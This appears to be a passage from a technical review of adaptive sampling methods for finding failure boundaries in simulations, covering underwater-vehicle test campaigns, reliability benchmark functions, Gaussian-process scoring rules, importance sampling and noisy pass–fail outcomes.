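The gradient rule placed its tests closer to the boundaries on average than the neighbour rule did, but it covered less of the boundaries and had lower precision. Its average distance could be smaller despite the lower precision if the neighbour rule placed many tests very close to boundaries and a few far away.

The formulas suggest why the gradient rule covers less. Suppose the result jumps from 1 to 0 between two tests a distance $\delta$ apart. The predicted slope is about $1/\delta$, so it gets steeper as the sampler adds tests and $\delta$ shrinks. With two parameters and the kernel that Mullins uses, the standard deviation falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$. The two effects cancel out, so the score hardly changes. The sampler can therefore keep adding tests to a stretch of boundary that already has many, and leave other stretches until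 later.

At a jump, the variance among neighbours stays about the same as they get closer, but their average distance falls. Halving the spacing therefore halves the neighbour rule's score, so the sampler soon moves to a stretch with fewer tests. With three parameters, halving the spacing lowers the gradient rule's score by only about 29%.

This calculation assumes a sharp jump and a fixed length-scale. On a gradual slope, the predicted gradient settles at its true value, so more tests do lower the gradient rule's score.

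### Parameters that don't affect the outcome

The neighbour rule measures distance across all parameters, including those that have no effect, so two scenarios may seem far apart even when the vehicle would behave identically in both. Mullins added up to ten irrelevant parameters to Plates3D and ran 10,000 tests for each version. The neighbour rule's precision fell by about 90%, and the rule soon performed no better than a Sobol sequence.

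He then added *sensitivity scaling*. After each batch, the algorithm fits a decision tree to the results and estimates how much each parameter matters. It multiplies each parameter's range by this estimate before measuring distances, so a change in an unimportant parameter adds little to the distance. With this scaling, precision fell by only about 15%.

The scaling could also hide a failure region. Suppose the time of day has no effect near the northern boundary, where most tests lie, but causes failures in another part of the test space. The algorithm might multiply the time range by 0.05. Two scenarios at opposite ends of the day would then be only 0.05 apart, so an area the sampler has never tested would look well covered. A Gaussian process with an overlong length-scale for one parameter has the same problem. Tests on Plates3D can't reveal this problem, because its added parameters are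 irrelevant everywhere.

### Noise at the boundaries and everywhere else

A real vehicle can pass a scenario once and fail it the next time because of sensor errors or changing currents. Mullins simulated this on Plates2D by replacing each sharp boundary with a band in which either outcome could occur. When the bands were narrow, the neighbour rule still found the boundaries more efficiently than a Sobol sequence. When their standard deviation reached 0.35 in normalized units, the bands overlapped across the whole test space and the sampler spread its tests almost evenly.

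Random errors throughout the test space were harder to handle. The neighbour rule's precision and coverage fell steeply as the error rate rose from 0 to 10%, although it still did better than the Sobol sequence. If 5% of outcomes are wrong and the rule uses ten neighbours, a point on a plateau has a 40% chance of having at least one neighbour with the wrong outcome. The sampler then treats that part of the plateau as a possible boundary.

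Without noise, every candidate on a plateau scores zero. Noise gives some candidates a positive score, which wastes tests but also weakens lock-in, because the tests that follow could land in a hidden failure region by chance.

### A mission with 18 parameters

The largest experiment used a simulated underwater mission that Mullins designed with input from test engineers at Keyport. The vehicle had to follow waypoints, survey three areas in a given order and transmit data from a fourth within a time window. It also had to avoid obstacles and a forbidden area, stay inside the operating area and return to a recovery point.

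The 18 parameters were:

- the mission's start time and the order of the three surveys
- the start and length of the transmission window
- the positions of the transmission area, the forbidden area, three small obstacles and two long barriers, with two coordinates each.

Each run had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the vehicle met all its mission goals, all its safety goals, both or neither. The four outcomes give six possible types of boundary. Mullins gave the vehicle poor decision-making software so that the outcomes would be more evenly distributed.

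He submitted one million runs chosen by a Sobol sequence and another million chosen by the neighbour rule with sensitivity scaling. After he removed invalid scenarios, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, about 850,000 Sobol runs and 883,000 neighbour-rule runs remained.

The most common boundary separated runs that met only the safety goals from runs that met neither set of goals. The neighbour rule placed a 20% smaller share of its boundary samples there than the Sobol sequence did, and at least a 50% larger share on each of the other five types of boundary. If these are relative changes, the Sobol sequence placed at least 71% of its boundary samples on the most common boundary. For example, that boundary's share might have fallen from 75% with the Sobol sequence to 60% with the neighbour rule, while the combined share of the other five rose from 25% to 40%.

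This sampler moved tests toward the rarer boundary types, which is evidence against lock-in here. If it had stayed at the first boundary it found, that would most likely have been the most common one, because random tests are most likely to land there. Its tests were also about 10% closer to the boundaries, on average, than those of the Sobol sequence.

Mullins didn't know where the true boundaries were, so he couldn't measure coverage. The six types group boundaries by outcome, and each type can include many separate boundaries. For example, hitting an obstacle and entering the forbidden area are both safety failures. The share for a type could rise while the sampler kept refining one boundary of that type and missed another. The Sobol sequence also found all the outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show that the neighbour rule can discover a type that evenly spread tests miss.

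The budget was also much larger than in most test campaigns. The sampler worked in batches of 10,000, and the first batch was random. A random batch of that size has practically no chance of missing a failure region that fills 0.1% of the test space, but a 37% chance of missing one that fills 0.01%. With 18 parameters, a region that small can still cover about 60% of each parameter's range.

Even with a million runs, tests in 18 dimensions are far apart. Mullins reports that a distance of 0.01 in this experiment corresponds to moving a small obstacle 457 metres, in an operating area 3 kilometres wide. The sensitivity scaling probably explains much of this, since the small obstacles had little effect on most missions. But a failure that depends on an obstacle's exact position could easily lie between two tests that the algorithm treats as close neighbours.

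### Boundaries inside a single outcome

Mullins later found that the sampler missed some boundaries between different behaviours with the same overall outcome. For example, two missions can both fail on safety, one because the vehicle hit an obstacle and the other because it ran out of fuel. If the sampler uses only overall safety and mission success, neighbouring samples all have the same outcome, so the score between the two behaviours is zero. This is the same plateau problem as before, but here the plateau can be a region of failure.

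Mullins showed this with an artificial function that has 12 outcome measures on three levels. When the neighbour rule used only the top level, the search sampled the main boundaries densely and the boundaries inside each outcome sparsely. He warns that adaptive search can make these inner boundaries harder to find. The underwater missions had many of them. One set of 853,000 runs, scored on 66 detailed measures, contained 153 distinct types of behaviour.

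Simulations with random ocean currents produced another case. In one scenario, the vehicle sometimes turned back early because it estimated that it didn't have enough fuel. The mission's pass–fail result varied less there than in some scenarios where the vehicle always followed almost the same path. The change in behaviour was clear only from how close the vehicle came to its survey area.

Scoring every detailed measure from the start would include these boundaries in the search but leave fewer tests for each. Mullins combined four separate two-parameter functions into one system with eight parameters and four outcomes. The more of these outcomes the neighbour rule searched at once, the worse it did on each. Sensitivity scaling reduced this loss but didn't remove it. He therefore recommends searching the overall outcomes first, looking for inner boundaries in the results, and then running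 a second search on the measures of interest.

The field test at Keyport used a similar approach. The engineers simulated 150,000 missions with 13 parameters. They spread 30,000 of the missions over the whole test space and chose the other 120,000 adaptively. About 123,000 missions finished successfully. From these, the engineers selected five pairs of scenarios on opposite sides of inner boundaries. They then ran about 2,000 small variations of each scenario.

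For two of the five pairs, the variations showed that the expected boundary was closer than the first search had indicated. Near the other three, they revealed boundaries that the first search had missed. One of these three pairs tested when the vehicle gives up on a waypoint. The variations showed that both scenarios were also close to a boundary between returning to finish the mission and going straight home.

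These extra runs proved useful in the water, where the currents differed from the simulated ones. As a result, the vehicle sometimes had more fuel or time than expected and ended up on the other side of a boundary. The engineers had expected such shifts for two of the pairs and prepared modified scenarios. All the behaviours they wanted to test occurred, although some paths differed from the first predictions.

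The new boundaries all lay close to scenarios the engineers had already selected. Small variations on those scenarios cannot reveal failure regions in distant parts of the test space, so the engineers still depended on the 30,000 evenly spread runs, and on any adaptive tests that happened to land in those regions, to find them.

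## Reliability benchmarks with several separate failure regions

Nobody knows the true failure boundaries of a realistic simulation like Mullins's underwater mission, so engineers who estimate failure probabilities often test their samplers on mathematical functions. They choose functions with several separate failure regions to check whether a sampler misses any.

Cole and colleagues tested the plain entropy score on three of these functions. In the constructed case, this score keeps a sampler at the first boundary it finds. Yet their sampler was among the best on all three, mainly because of how it searched for the highest score.

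### Three functions with rare failures

| | Branin-Hoo | Ishigami | Hartmann-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Separate failure regions | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Share of the test space that fails | 0.97% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Initial tests | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Total tests | 30 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that no initial test fails | 0.91 | 0.997 | 0.94 |

The last row is calculated as if the initial tests were independent. By that calculation, almost every run started without a known failure, so a chance failure in the initial tests rarely confined the sampler to one region. The sampler had to find its first failure by following passing results closer and closer to the threshold, which works because the functions are smooth. On the Ishigami function, 200 random tests would have a 2% chance of containing any failure.

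In a separate comparison, Cole and colleagues moved the Ishigami threshold so that about 0.1% of the test space failed. They fitted one surrogate model to 200 evenly spread tests and another to 30 such tests plus 170 adaptive ones. Over 50 repetitions, the 200 evenly spread tests often missed some failure regions and gave much lower sensitivity than the combined set.

### Six rival scoring rules

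Cole and colleagues compared the entropy rule with six others. Three of these score each scenario on its own:

- expected feasibility
- the Ranjan rule, which is similar but uses squared distances from the threshold
- targeted mean squared error, which weights the model's variance by how close the prediction is to the threshold.

The other three add up uncertainty over the whole test space. They are stepwise uncertainty reduction, the contour entropy of Marques and colleagues, and an integrated version of targeted mean squared error. Cole and colleagues also tried a version of their own rule that picks five or ten tests at a time.

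They ran each rule 30 times on each function.

| Function | Final sensitivity | Error in the predicted failure volume |
|---|---|---|
| Branin-Hoo | Similar for all rules | Entropy rule level with the integrating rules and better than the other three |
| Ishigami | Ranjan rule ahead of the entropy rule on average | Entropy rule far better than the Ranjan rule |
| Hartmann-6 | Entropy rule high and more consistent | Entropy rule better than the others by a factor of nearly ten |

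On Branin-Hoo, the entropy rule and the contour entropy rule pulled ahead early, but the others caught up by the thirtieth test. Any lock-in there was probably short. The batch version performed about as well as the one-at-a-time version on all three functions.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rules. Five of the six rules compared with the entropy rule ran in a different software package, which used a genetic algorithm to search for the highest score. The search for the entropy rule used hill climbing from a single starting point. The packages also fitted their Gaussian processes separately, so part of the difference in results may come from the search or the fitting.

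Computing times also differed widely, partly for the same reasons. One Hartmann-6 run took 4.4 minutes with the entropy rule, about an hour with the competing methods that score single scenarios, and 109 to 428 minutes with those that integrate.

### Missed regions and badly drawn ones

Cole and colleagues report sensitivity and volume error for all the failure regions together, not how many regions each rule found. The Ishigami function shows why this matters. Its formula is

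$$f(x) = \sin x_1 + 5\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\,x_3^4\sin x_1,$$

where each parameter runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. A scenario fails when $f$ is below about −10.24. The function reaches its minimum of −10.74 at six points, where $x_1 = -\pi/2$, $x_2$ is $-\pi$, 0 or $\pi$, and $x_3$ is $-\pi$ or $\pi$.

The edge of the test space cuts the four regions at $x_2 = \pm\pi$ in half. Each of these four holds 12.5% of the failure volume, and each of the two regions at $x_2 = 0$ holds 25%. All six span less than 1% of the range of $x_3$.

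| What the surrogate model predicts | Sensitivity | Predicted failure volume |
|---|---|---|
| Five regions exactly, with one small region missing | 87.5% | 12.5% too small |
| All six regions, each 12.5% too small | 87.5% | 12.5% too small |
| Five regions, each 25% too large, with one small region missing | 87.5% | 9% too large |

The first two rows have identical scores, although only the first surrogate model misses a region. An engineer repeating the comparison could tell the two models apart by recording which regions contain at least one failing test.

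If sensitivity is high, the predicted volume can't be much too small, so a large volume error must come from passing scenarios that the model classifies as failures. The Ranjan rule therefore probably found most of the Ishigami regions but overestimated their size. On Hartmann-6, the entropy rule had high sensitivity and a small volume error, so it must have found both regions in most runs, unless one is much smaller than the other. The other methods' lower scores could come from missing regions or from estimating their boundaries poorly.

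### How a short candidate list adds exploration

A search that always found the point of highest entropy would keep returning to the known boundary. Cole and colleagues' search instead climbs from the best of a few random candidates and often ends at a lower peak.

Suppose the high-entropy areas around the known Ishigami regions fill 1% of the test space. In 74% of rounds, none of the 30 candidates would land in those areas. The climb would then start elsewhere and could end at the boundary of an undiscovered region or in a sparsely tested corner.

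Cole and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter function after 20 tests. The search stopped at a peak slightly lower than the highest one, but that peak was close to the true boundary, so the test was still useful.

The random start also helps when the surrogate model is overconfident about a misplaced boundary. A thorough search would keep returning to that boundary because entropy is high there, while a search from a few random candidates often starts somewhere else.

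The batch version also explores by drawing a new candidate list for each test in the batch, and by running the original candidate instead of the climb's endpoint when a climb ends too close to another test.

To check how much the search mattered, Cole and colleagues replaced it with a random list of 1,000 candidates and no climb. On Ishigami, the entropy rule then did clearly worse, whether the list stayed the same or changed every round.

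This test changes both the list length and the use of a climb, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the short list. A list of 1,000 Ishigami scenarios contains only 0.1 failures on average, so without a climb the sampler can rarely test right at the boundary. Comparing short and long lists, both followed by a climb, would isolate the effect of list length.

### Grids that miss the failure regions

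Rules that add up uncertainty over the whole test space should be less prone to refining only one failure boundary, because an unvisited area keeps adding to the total. But the sampler estimates this total from a finite set of points, and an area without any of those points adds nothing to the estimate.

Cole and colleagues used 1,000 such points with the contour entropy rule. The table shows how many of these points would lie inside a failure region if placed at random.

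| Function | Points | Expected number in failure regions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin-Hoo | 1,000 | 9.7 | below 0.01% |
| Hartmann-6 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 33% |
| Ishigami | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Ishigami | 10,000 | 1.0 | 36% |

The rule did very well on Branin-Hoo but poorly on the other two functions. Stepwise uncertainty reduction and the integrated version of targeted mean squared error, which used their package's default points, also did very poorly on Ishigami.

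If some points lie near one failure region but none lie near another, the total falls only when the sampler refines the first. Testing the second region would improve the map but not change the total much. The rule can therefore lock the sampler onto the first region even though the surrogate model still assigns high uncertainty to the second.

The experiments support this explanation. On Ishigami, when the contour entropy rule used 1,000 points to search for its next test, changing the search method made little difference. With 10,000 points, the rule performed significantly better under every search method. Even 10,000 points would almost never include one in each of the six failure regions, but a point outside those regions still helps if the model's prediction there is uncertain, and early in a run the uncertain areas are much larger than the failure regions.

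With a fixed candidate list, the larger set of points raised the time for one Ishigami run from 17.8 to 32.4 minutes. Cole and colleagues think large sets may be impractical for problems like Hartmann-6 with current software.

### From a map to a failure probability

Engineers often use the finished surrogate model for *importance sampling*. They run extra simulations mostly where the model predicts failures, then weight the results to correct for this choice. If the model has missed a failure region, few or none of the extra simulations may sample it.

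Cole and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulations, including those used to build the model. A model built from evenly spread simulations often predicted no failures, which made the estimated failure probability zero. With the entropy rule, the estimates centred on the true values of about 1.9 in 10,000 for Ishigami and 1 in 100,000 for Hartmann-6.

An accurate estimate doesn't prove that the sampler found every region. In the Ishigami experiment, the most likely scenarios were close to only four of the six regions. Missing one of the other two would hardly have changed the estimate.

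They also applied the entropy rule to a simulated impact on a NASA spacesuit, where each run took 18 hours on ten processor cores. They found that the 200 tests were more spread out than those of a comparison design, and took this as circumstantial evidence that the method works. But the comparison design concentrated its tests around the most likely conditions, so the wider spread is weak evidence that the rule avoids lock-in. The true number of failure regions is also unknown.

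### Balancing entropy against uncertainty

Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2024), in *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, call the short candidate list sensible but ad hoc. Using a short list adds exploration by making the search for the highest entropy deliberately poor. Their method builds exploration into the rule for choosing samples.

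The sampler gives each candidate two scores, entropy and standard deviation. The candidates for which no other candidate has higher values of both form the *Pareto front*, and the sampler picks one of them at random. The table shows this selection for the constructed case, with two extra candidates.

| Candidate | Entropy | Standard deviation | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the known boundary | 0.693 | 0.10 | Yes |
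| Slightly off the known boundary | 0.500 | 0.08 | No |
| Near an earlier passing test | 0.010 | 0.30 | No |
| In the unvisited area | 0.245 | 1.00 | Yes |

The candidate with the highest standard deviation is always on the Pareto front, however unlikely it is to fail. If the front has ten candidates, the sampler picks that one in about one round in ten. The products proposed by Bryan and colleagues also combine the two scores, but their leaving points become tiny when failures are rare. The Pareto front avoids this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

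The order also protects against an underestimated prior standard deviation, because shrinking every standard deviation by the same factor doesn't change which candidate is most uncertain. A length-scale that is too long for one parameter can still cause problems, because it changes which areas look uncertain.

Booth and colleagues place candidates in the gaps between earlier tests. They connect the tests into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and put a candidate at the centre of each. They also put candidates between the outermost tests and the edge of the test space. The method becomes hard to compute at around eight parameters.

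They also replace the ordinary Gaussian process with a *deep Gaussian process*, which passes the parameters through one layer of Gaussian processes before another predicts the result. This lets the function change quickly in one part of the test space and slowly in another, which helps when a narrow failure region sits on a wide plateau and a single length-scale fits poorly.

One test function has two plateaus with a steep drop between them. With five parameters and 150 tests, Cole and colleagues' sampler sometimes did worse than evenly spread tests, which Booth and colleagues attribute to clustering. The function has only one failure region, which fills about 31% of the test space, so the problem was uneven coverage of one boundary rather than a missed region.

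Results were similar on a second function with a more intricate boundary. In one run shown, with 300 tests, the entropy sampler clustered its tests, while the Pareto sampler covered more of the boundary. Booth and colleagues also tried the Pareto rule with an ordinary Gaussian process, which did worse than the deep Gaussian process, so the surrogate model mattered as well as the score.

They then simulated airflow around a wing section with seven parameters. With as few as 200 tests, the adaptive method outperformed 500 evenly spread ones, which saved nearly 12 hours of computing. All the failures occurred at low angles of attack and high speeds, so this problem may have no second region to miss.

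Booth and colleagues warn that their method may do worse than the one by Cole and colleagues when the failure region is very small, because theirs spends more tests on exploration. They don't test it on Ishigami or Hartmann-6, where this disadvantage would be most likely to appear.

### Concentrating tests on purpose

A sampler can change how it balances exploration and refinement during a run. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* divides the run into two stages. The first searches for boundaries, using Cole and colleagues' method with ordinary Gaussian processes or the Pareto rule with deep ones. The second runs the remaining tests on the scenarios with the highest entropy, all drawn from the conditions the system is likely to meet.

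In the first stage, the method updates its estimate of the failure probability after every ten tests by using the surrogate model to classify a large random sample of scenarios. The stage ends once two successive changes in the estimate are smaller than the random error expected from a sample of that size and the run contains a minimum number of failures, ten by default.

The paper tests this on four functions, with 30 repetitions each.

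| Function | Failure probability | Initial tests | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie (two parameters) | 0.0075% | 20 | 150 |
| Ishigami (three parameters) | 0.019% | 50 | 300 |
| Plateau (four parameters) | 0.043% | 30 | 200 |
| Hartmann-6 (six parameters) | 0.001% | 100 | 600 |

The first stage always ended before the tests ran out, but its length varied considerably between repetitions. According to the paper, this variation was partly due to luck in the initial design.

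The two-stage design estimated the failure probability better than continued boundary search on three functions and about equally well on Herbie. Both methods used the same first stage, so they had missed the same regions when it ended. Continued boundary search had more opportunity to find those regions afterward, but its estimates were no better. This suggests that misclassified scenarios near known boundaries caused more of the remaining error than missed regions did.

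However, the stopping rule can't detect lock-in. Herbie has four failure regions in this experiment. Suppose each contributed a quarter of the failure probability and the sampler had found only three. The estimate would settle near 0.0056% instead of 0.0075%. With the paper's sample of 35 million scenarios, the expected random error would be about 0.00013 percentage points. The first stage would end once further tests on the three known boundaries changed the estimate by less than this error twice in a row. The rule also requires ten failures, but they could all come from the same region.

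The second stage would probably not find the fourth region either. It has at most 110 tests on Herbie, and the 35 million available scenarios usually include more than enough near the known boundaries to use up those tests. It concentrates tests there by design, which is efficient only if the first stage has found every region that matters.

The paper also describes an attempt to skip the search over the whole test space by starting with random scenarios from the likely operating conditions and choosing all later tests from the same sample. Most of the initial scenarios were far from any failure, the first surrogate models were very poor, and the adaptive tests couldn't correct them. This bad start was enough to make the search fail, even with a scoring rule that had worked well elsewhere.

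### Sampling in proportion to the chance of failure

The two-stage paper found importance sampling too variable when simulations are scarce. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, return to importance sampling with a method that uses every simulation both to train the surrogate model and to estimate the failure probability.

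The method draws tests at random instead of picking the scenario with the highest score. A scenario's chance of being drawn is approximately proportional to its likelihood of occurring multiplied by its predicted chance of failure. An unvisited area therefore receives tests according to its total chance of failure, which can add up from many small chances spread over a large area.

Suppose all scenarios are equally likely, a known failure region fills 1% of the test space, and an unvisited area fills 25%. The table shows the approximate share of these draws that would land in the unvisited area rather than in the known region.

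| Gap in the unvisited area | Chance of failure at each point | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 63% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.08% |

At a gap of 2.5, the standard straddle rule would sample only near the known boundary, but this method would still place about one draw in eight in the unvisited area. At a gap of 4, this method would place fewer than one draw in a thousand there.

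The method therefore also draws some tests without using the surrogate model. The share of tests drawn this way starts at 30% and falls as $0.3/n^\gamma$, where $n$ is the number of rounds and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, about 28 of 500 adaptive tests would be drawn this way.

Renganathan and Booth ran the method on Herbie with all scenarios equally likely and a failure probability of 0.2%. In the run they display, the five starting tests missed three of the four failure regions, but the sampler had identified all four by test 45. It more likely found the other regions by testing where it predicted a small chance of failure than through unguided draws. With $\gamma = 0.5$, only about seven of the first 40 adaptive tests would be unguided, and seven random tests have a 1.4% chance of hitting any failure. This suggests that, on a smooth function, a sampler that gives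 weight to unlikely failures can recover from an unlucky start.

Over ten repetitions, the estimate settled after about 100 simulations. With a higher threshold and a failure probability of 0.009%, it took about 200. An earlier method, Gaussian process adaptive importance sampling, consistently overestimated the failure probability. Renganathan and Booth point out that it has no built-in exploration and can miss isolated regions if the starting tests aren't varied enough. But a missed region would normally make an estimate too low, so the overestimate is not direct evidence that the method kept refining one failure boundary and missed others.

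The sampler provably visits every part of the test space eventually, because its unguided draws never stop completely. This guarantee gives little protection in a run of a few hundred simulations. If the surrogate model assigns almost no chance of failure to a region that fills 0.05% of the space, 28 unguided draws would miss it 98.6% of the time.

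## Scores for one point and scores for the whole space when outcomes are noisy or pass–fail

On the reliability benchmarks, running a scenario twice gives the same number, so one test of each scenario is enough. Other simulations include random sensor errors or currents, and some return only pass or fail. Each test then provides less information, and some scores at a known boundary fall much more slowly. *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (2025) notes that with noise, finding a level set typically takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

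### Repeated tests of a coin toss

Suppose the engineers count a scenario as failing if its pass probability is below 0.5, and one scenario on the boundary passes exactly half the time. The sampler starts with every pass probability equally likely. After $n$ tests, half of them passes, its estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n+3}}.$$

The table shows three scores for this scenario. The last, a *look-ahead* score, is how much one more test should reduce the chance of misclassifying the scenario.

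| Tests so far | Standard deviation | Uncertainty sampling | Straddle | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The uncertainty sampling score never falls. The other two scores are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so reducing them to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many tests.

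Suppose the predicted pass probability in an unvisited area is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap to the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations, as in the earlier constructed case, and the straddle score is 0.092. The sampler moves there after about 110 tests of the boundary scenario. Tests of neighbouring scenarios count toward the 110, but there are many scenarios along the boundary.

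The look-ahead score never sends the sampler to the unvisited area. If the model uses a beta distribution for the pass probability there, a scenario in that area has about a 10% chance of belonging to a failure region. One failed test would raise that chance to 33%, and one pass would lower it to 5%. The model would classify the scenario as passing either way, so the expected chance of misclassifying it stays at 10% and the score is zero.

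Measuring uncertainty with entropy avoids this problem, because entropy falls on average even when the classification stays the same. In this example, the entropy version moves to the unvisited area after four tests of the boundary scenario.

A simulator can also return only pass or fail without any randomness. Repeating a test then gives no new information, but a pass still doesn't show how close the test came to failing.

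### Looking ahead at one point or at the whole space

Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, study pass–fail outcomes in perception experiments, where a person either detects a faint stimulus or doesn't. Most of their look-ahead scores have the form

$$a(x) = U_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\text{after a test at } x}\right],$$

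where $U$ is a measure of uncertainty about which side of the threshold a point lies on. A one-point score measures $U$ only at the candidate $x$. A whole-space score adds it up over the test space, as stepwise uncertainty reduction does, here using 500 reference points.

With pass–fail outcomes, the updated Gaussian process has no exact formula. But Letham and colleagues derive an exact formula for the probability that any given point lies below the threshold after a pass or a failure at $x$. This makes the whole-space scores practical to compute, and choosing a test generally took less than a second.

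Scores for one point and scores for the whole space differ most at the edges of the test space, where a parameter reaches the limit of its range. A Gaussian process is usually most uncertain there because it has tests on only one side. A test at an edge therefore reveals much about that point but less about the rest of the space. With two parameters, only a quarter of the neighbourhood around a corner lies inside the test space, and with six, 1/64 does.

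They compared eight ways of choosing tests:

- the straddle rule
- one-point look-ahead, using either misclassification or entropy
- whole-space look-ahead, using either misclassification or entropy
- an approximate version of whole-space misclassification
- a new whole-space score, the expected change in the volume classified as below the threshold
- a Sobol sequence.

The results are Brier scores averaged over 280 runs, each of which started with 10 evenly spread tests. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a point lies below the threshold and the true value, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

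| Function | Parameters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination task | 2 | All adaptive rules beat the Sobol sequence, with straddle and one-point entropy among the best |
| Pass–fail version of Hartmann-6 | 6 | One-point entropy much worse than the Sobol sequence |
| Discrimination task | 8 | Straddle and both one-point rules much worse than the Sobol sequence |

Whole-space entropy and the volume score did well on all three functions. Whole-space misclassification was less reliable and seemed to lead to too little exploration with eight parameters. The coin-toss example suggests that this happens because a test that can't change any classification on its own adds nothing to a misclassification score.

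The discrimination tasks are especially noisy. A person who can't detect the stimulus still guesses correctly half the time, so the success probability ranges only from 0.5 to 1, and the threshold is 0.75. At the threshold, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.43, almost as large as that whole range.

Letham and colleagues also recorded how many adaptive tests fell within 5% of an edge of the test space. On the six-parameter function, the shares were:

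| Rule | Tests near an edge |
|---|---|
| One-point entropy | 99% |
| Whole-space entropy | 80% |
| Volume score | 55% |
| Sobol sequence | 47% |

Even coverage should give about the Sobol figure, since $1-0.9^6$ is 47%. The one-point rule placed almost all its tests near edges, and Letham and colleagues explain that it gets stuck there because noisy tests never reduce the uncertainty enough. This resembles lock-in, but the sampler is stuck where the model is uncertain, which may or may not include a known failure boundary.

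A larger initial design helped the one-point entropy rule. On the six-parameter function, it did much worse than the Sobol sequence with 10 initial tests out of 750, but slightly better with 250. The whole-space rules still outperformed it, and they did best with the smallest initial designs.

The final experiment used a real perception task, in which one of the researchers judged 1,000 images that varied in contrast, size and other properties. The team fitted a six-parameter model to the answers and used it to simulate new ones. The straddle and one-point rules again failed to beat the Sobol sequence, while the whole-space rules did best.

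These results show that whole-space scores map a noisy function more accurately when there are many parameters. They provide less evidence about missed boundaries. On the two-parameter function, the success probability rises steadily with stimulus strength, so the boundary is a single curve and there is no second one to miss. The Brier score also gives little weight to small regions. It uses 1,000 test points, and there is a 37% chance that none of them falls in a region that fills 0.1% of the space.

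### Noisy values and the choice of model

A noisy measurement of distance or cost carries more information than a pass or failure, but a single test still doesn't settle the scenario. Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2018), in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, give the effect of one test on the standard deviation $\sigma$ at the tested point. If the noise has standard deviation $\tau$, then

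$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Without noise, one test of a scenario reduces its $\sigma$ to zero. With noise, $n$ tests of the same scenario reduce it from 1 to $\tau/\sqrt{\tau^2+n}$. For the earlier constructed case, where the unvisited area has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the next table shows how many times the sampler tests one boundary scenario before the unvisited area scores higher.

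| Noise | Straddle | One-point misclassification, exact | One-point misclassification, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | about 30 | 2 |
| 1 | 18 | about 5,000 | 1 |

The exact score is slow to send tests to the unvisited area because a single noisy result there would rarely change the area's classification. Lyu and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that a test lowers the uncertainty but leaves the predicted mean unchanged. Their approximate score is zero exactly on the estimated boundary, so the sampler tests on either side of it. The approximation also greatly overstates the benefit of a test in the unvisited area, which makes the sampler explore more. Letham and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiments, where the approximate whole-space score generally did better than the exact one.

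Lyu and colleagues compared four main surrogate models:

- an ordinary Gaussian process, which assumes normally distributed noise
- a Gaussian process with Student-t noise, which allows for occasional extreme results
- a Student-t process, which replaces the Gaussian process itself with a heavier-tailed version
- a classification model, which uses only whether each result is above or below the threshold.

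They combined each model with four scoring rules: a straddle rule with an adjustable multiplier, targeted mean squared error, one-point look-ahead and whole-space look-ahead. The test functions had one, two and six parameters, with budgets of 100, 150 and 1,000 tests. They ran each combination 100 times under four kinds of noise. Two were Student-t noise at 10% and 50% of the function's range, one was a mixture of normal distributions, and one was Student-t noise whose scale grew across the test space from 0.4 to 2 times the range.

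The table gives the average share of the six-parameter test space that each model misclassified, using the best scoring rule for that model.

| Model | Small noise | Large noise | Mixture | Varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 3.8% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Gaussian process with Student-t noise | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Student-t process | 1.3% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 10.7% |
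| Classification model | 8.0% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 11.1% |

The Gaussian process with Student-t noise was significantly better than the other models in eight of the twelve combinations of function and noise. Using only the sign of each result sometimes helped by removing outliers, but with six parameters, losing the size of each result hurt more than removing outliers helped.

With few parameters, the model seems to have mattered more than the rule. In a separate comparison with two parameters and large noise, varying the straddle multiplier from 0.5 to 10 changed the average error by less than 0.7 percentage points. Switching from the ordinary model to one with Student-t noise lowered it by 0.9 to 1.4 points. This comparison used only 20 runs per setting, and the errors varied by about two points between runs.

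The choice of rule mattered more with six parameters. Whole-space look-ahead was the best rule in one of the sixteen combinations of model and noise with one parameter, in three with two parameters and in eleven with six. Lyu and colleagues advise choosing the model and the rule together, because a rule that suits one model can do badly with another. For example, the classification model generally did worse with whole-space look-ahead when there were few parameters.

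On the two-parameter function with large noise, the rules also placed their tests differently. The straddle rule stayed close to the estimated boundary. Targeted mean squared error clustered its tests on a few stretches of the boundary and along the edges of the test space, with about 45% on the edges. One-point look-ahead put a similar share on the edges, and whole-space look-ahead put about 30% there. Exact repeats were rare, with at least 145 different scenarios among the 150 tests.

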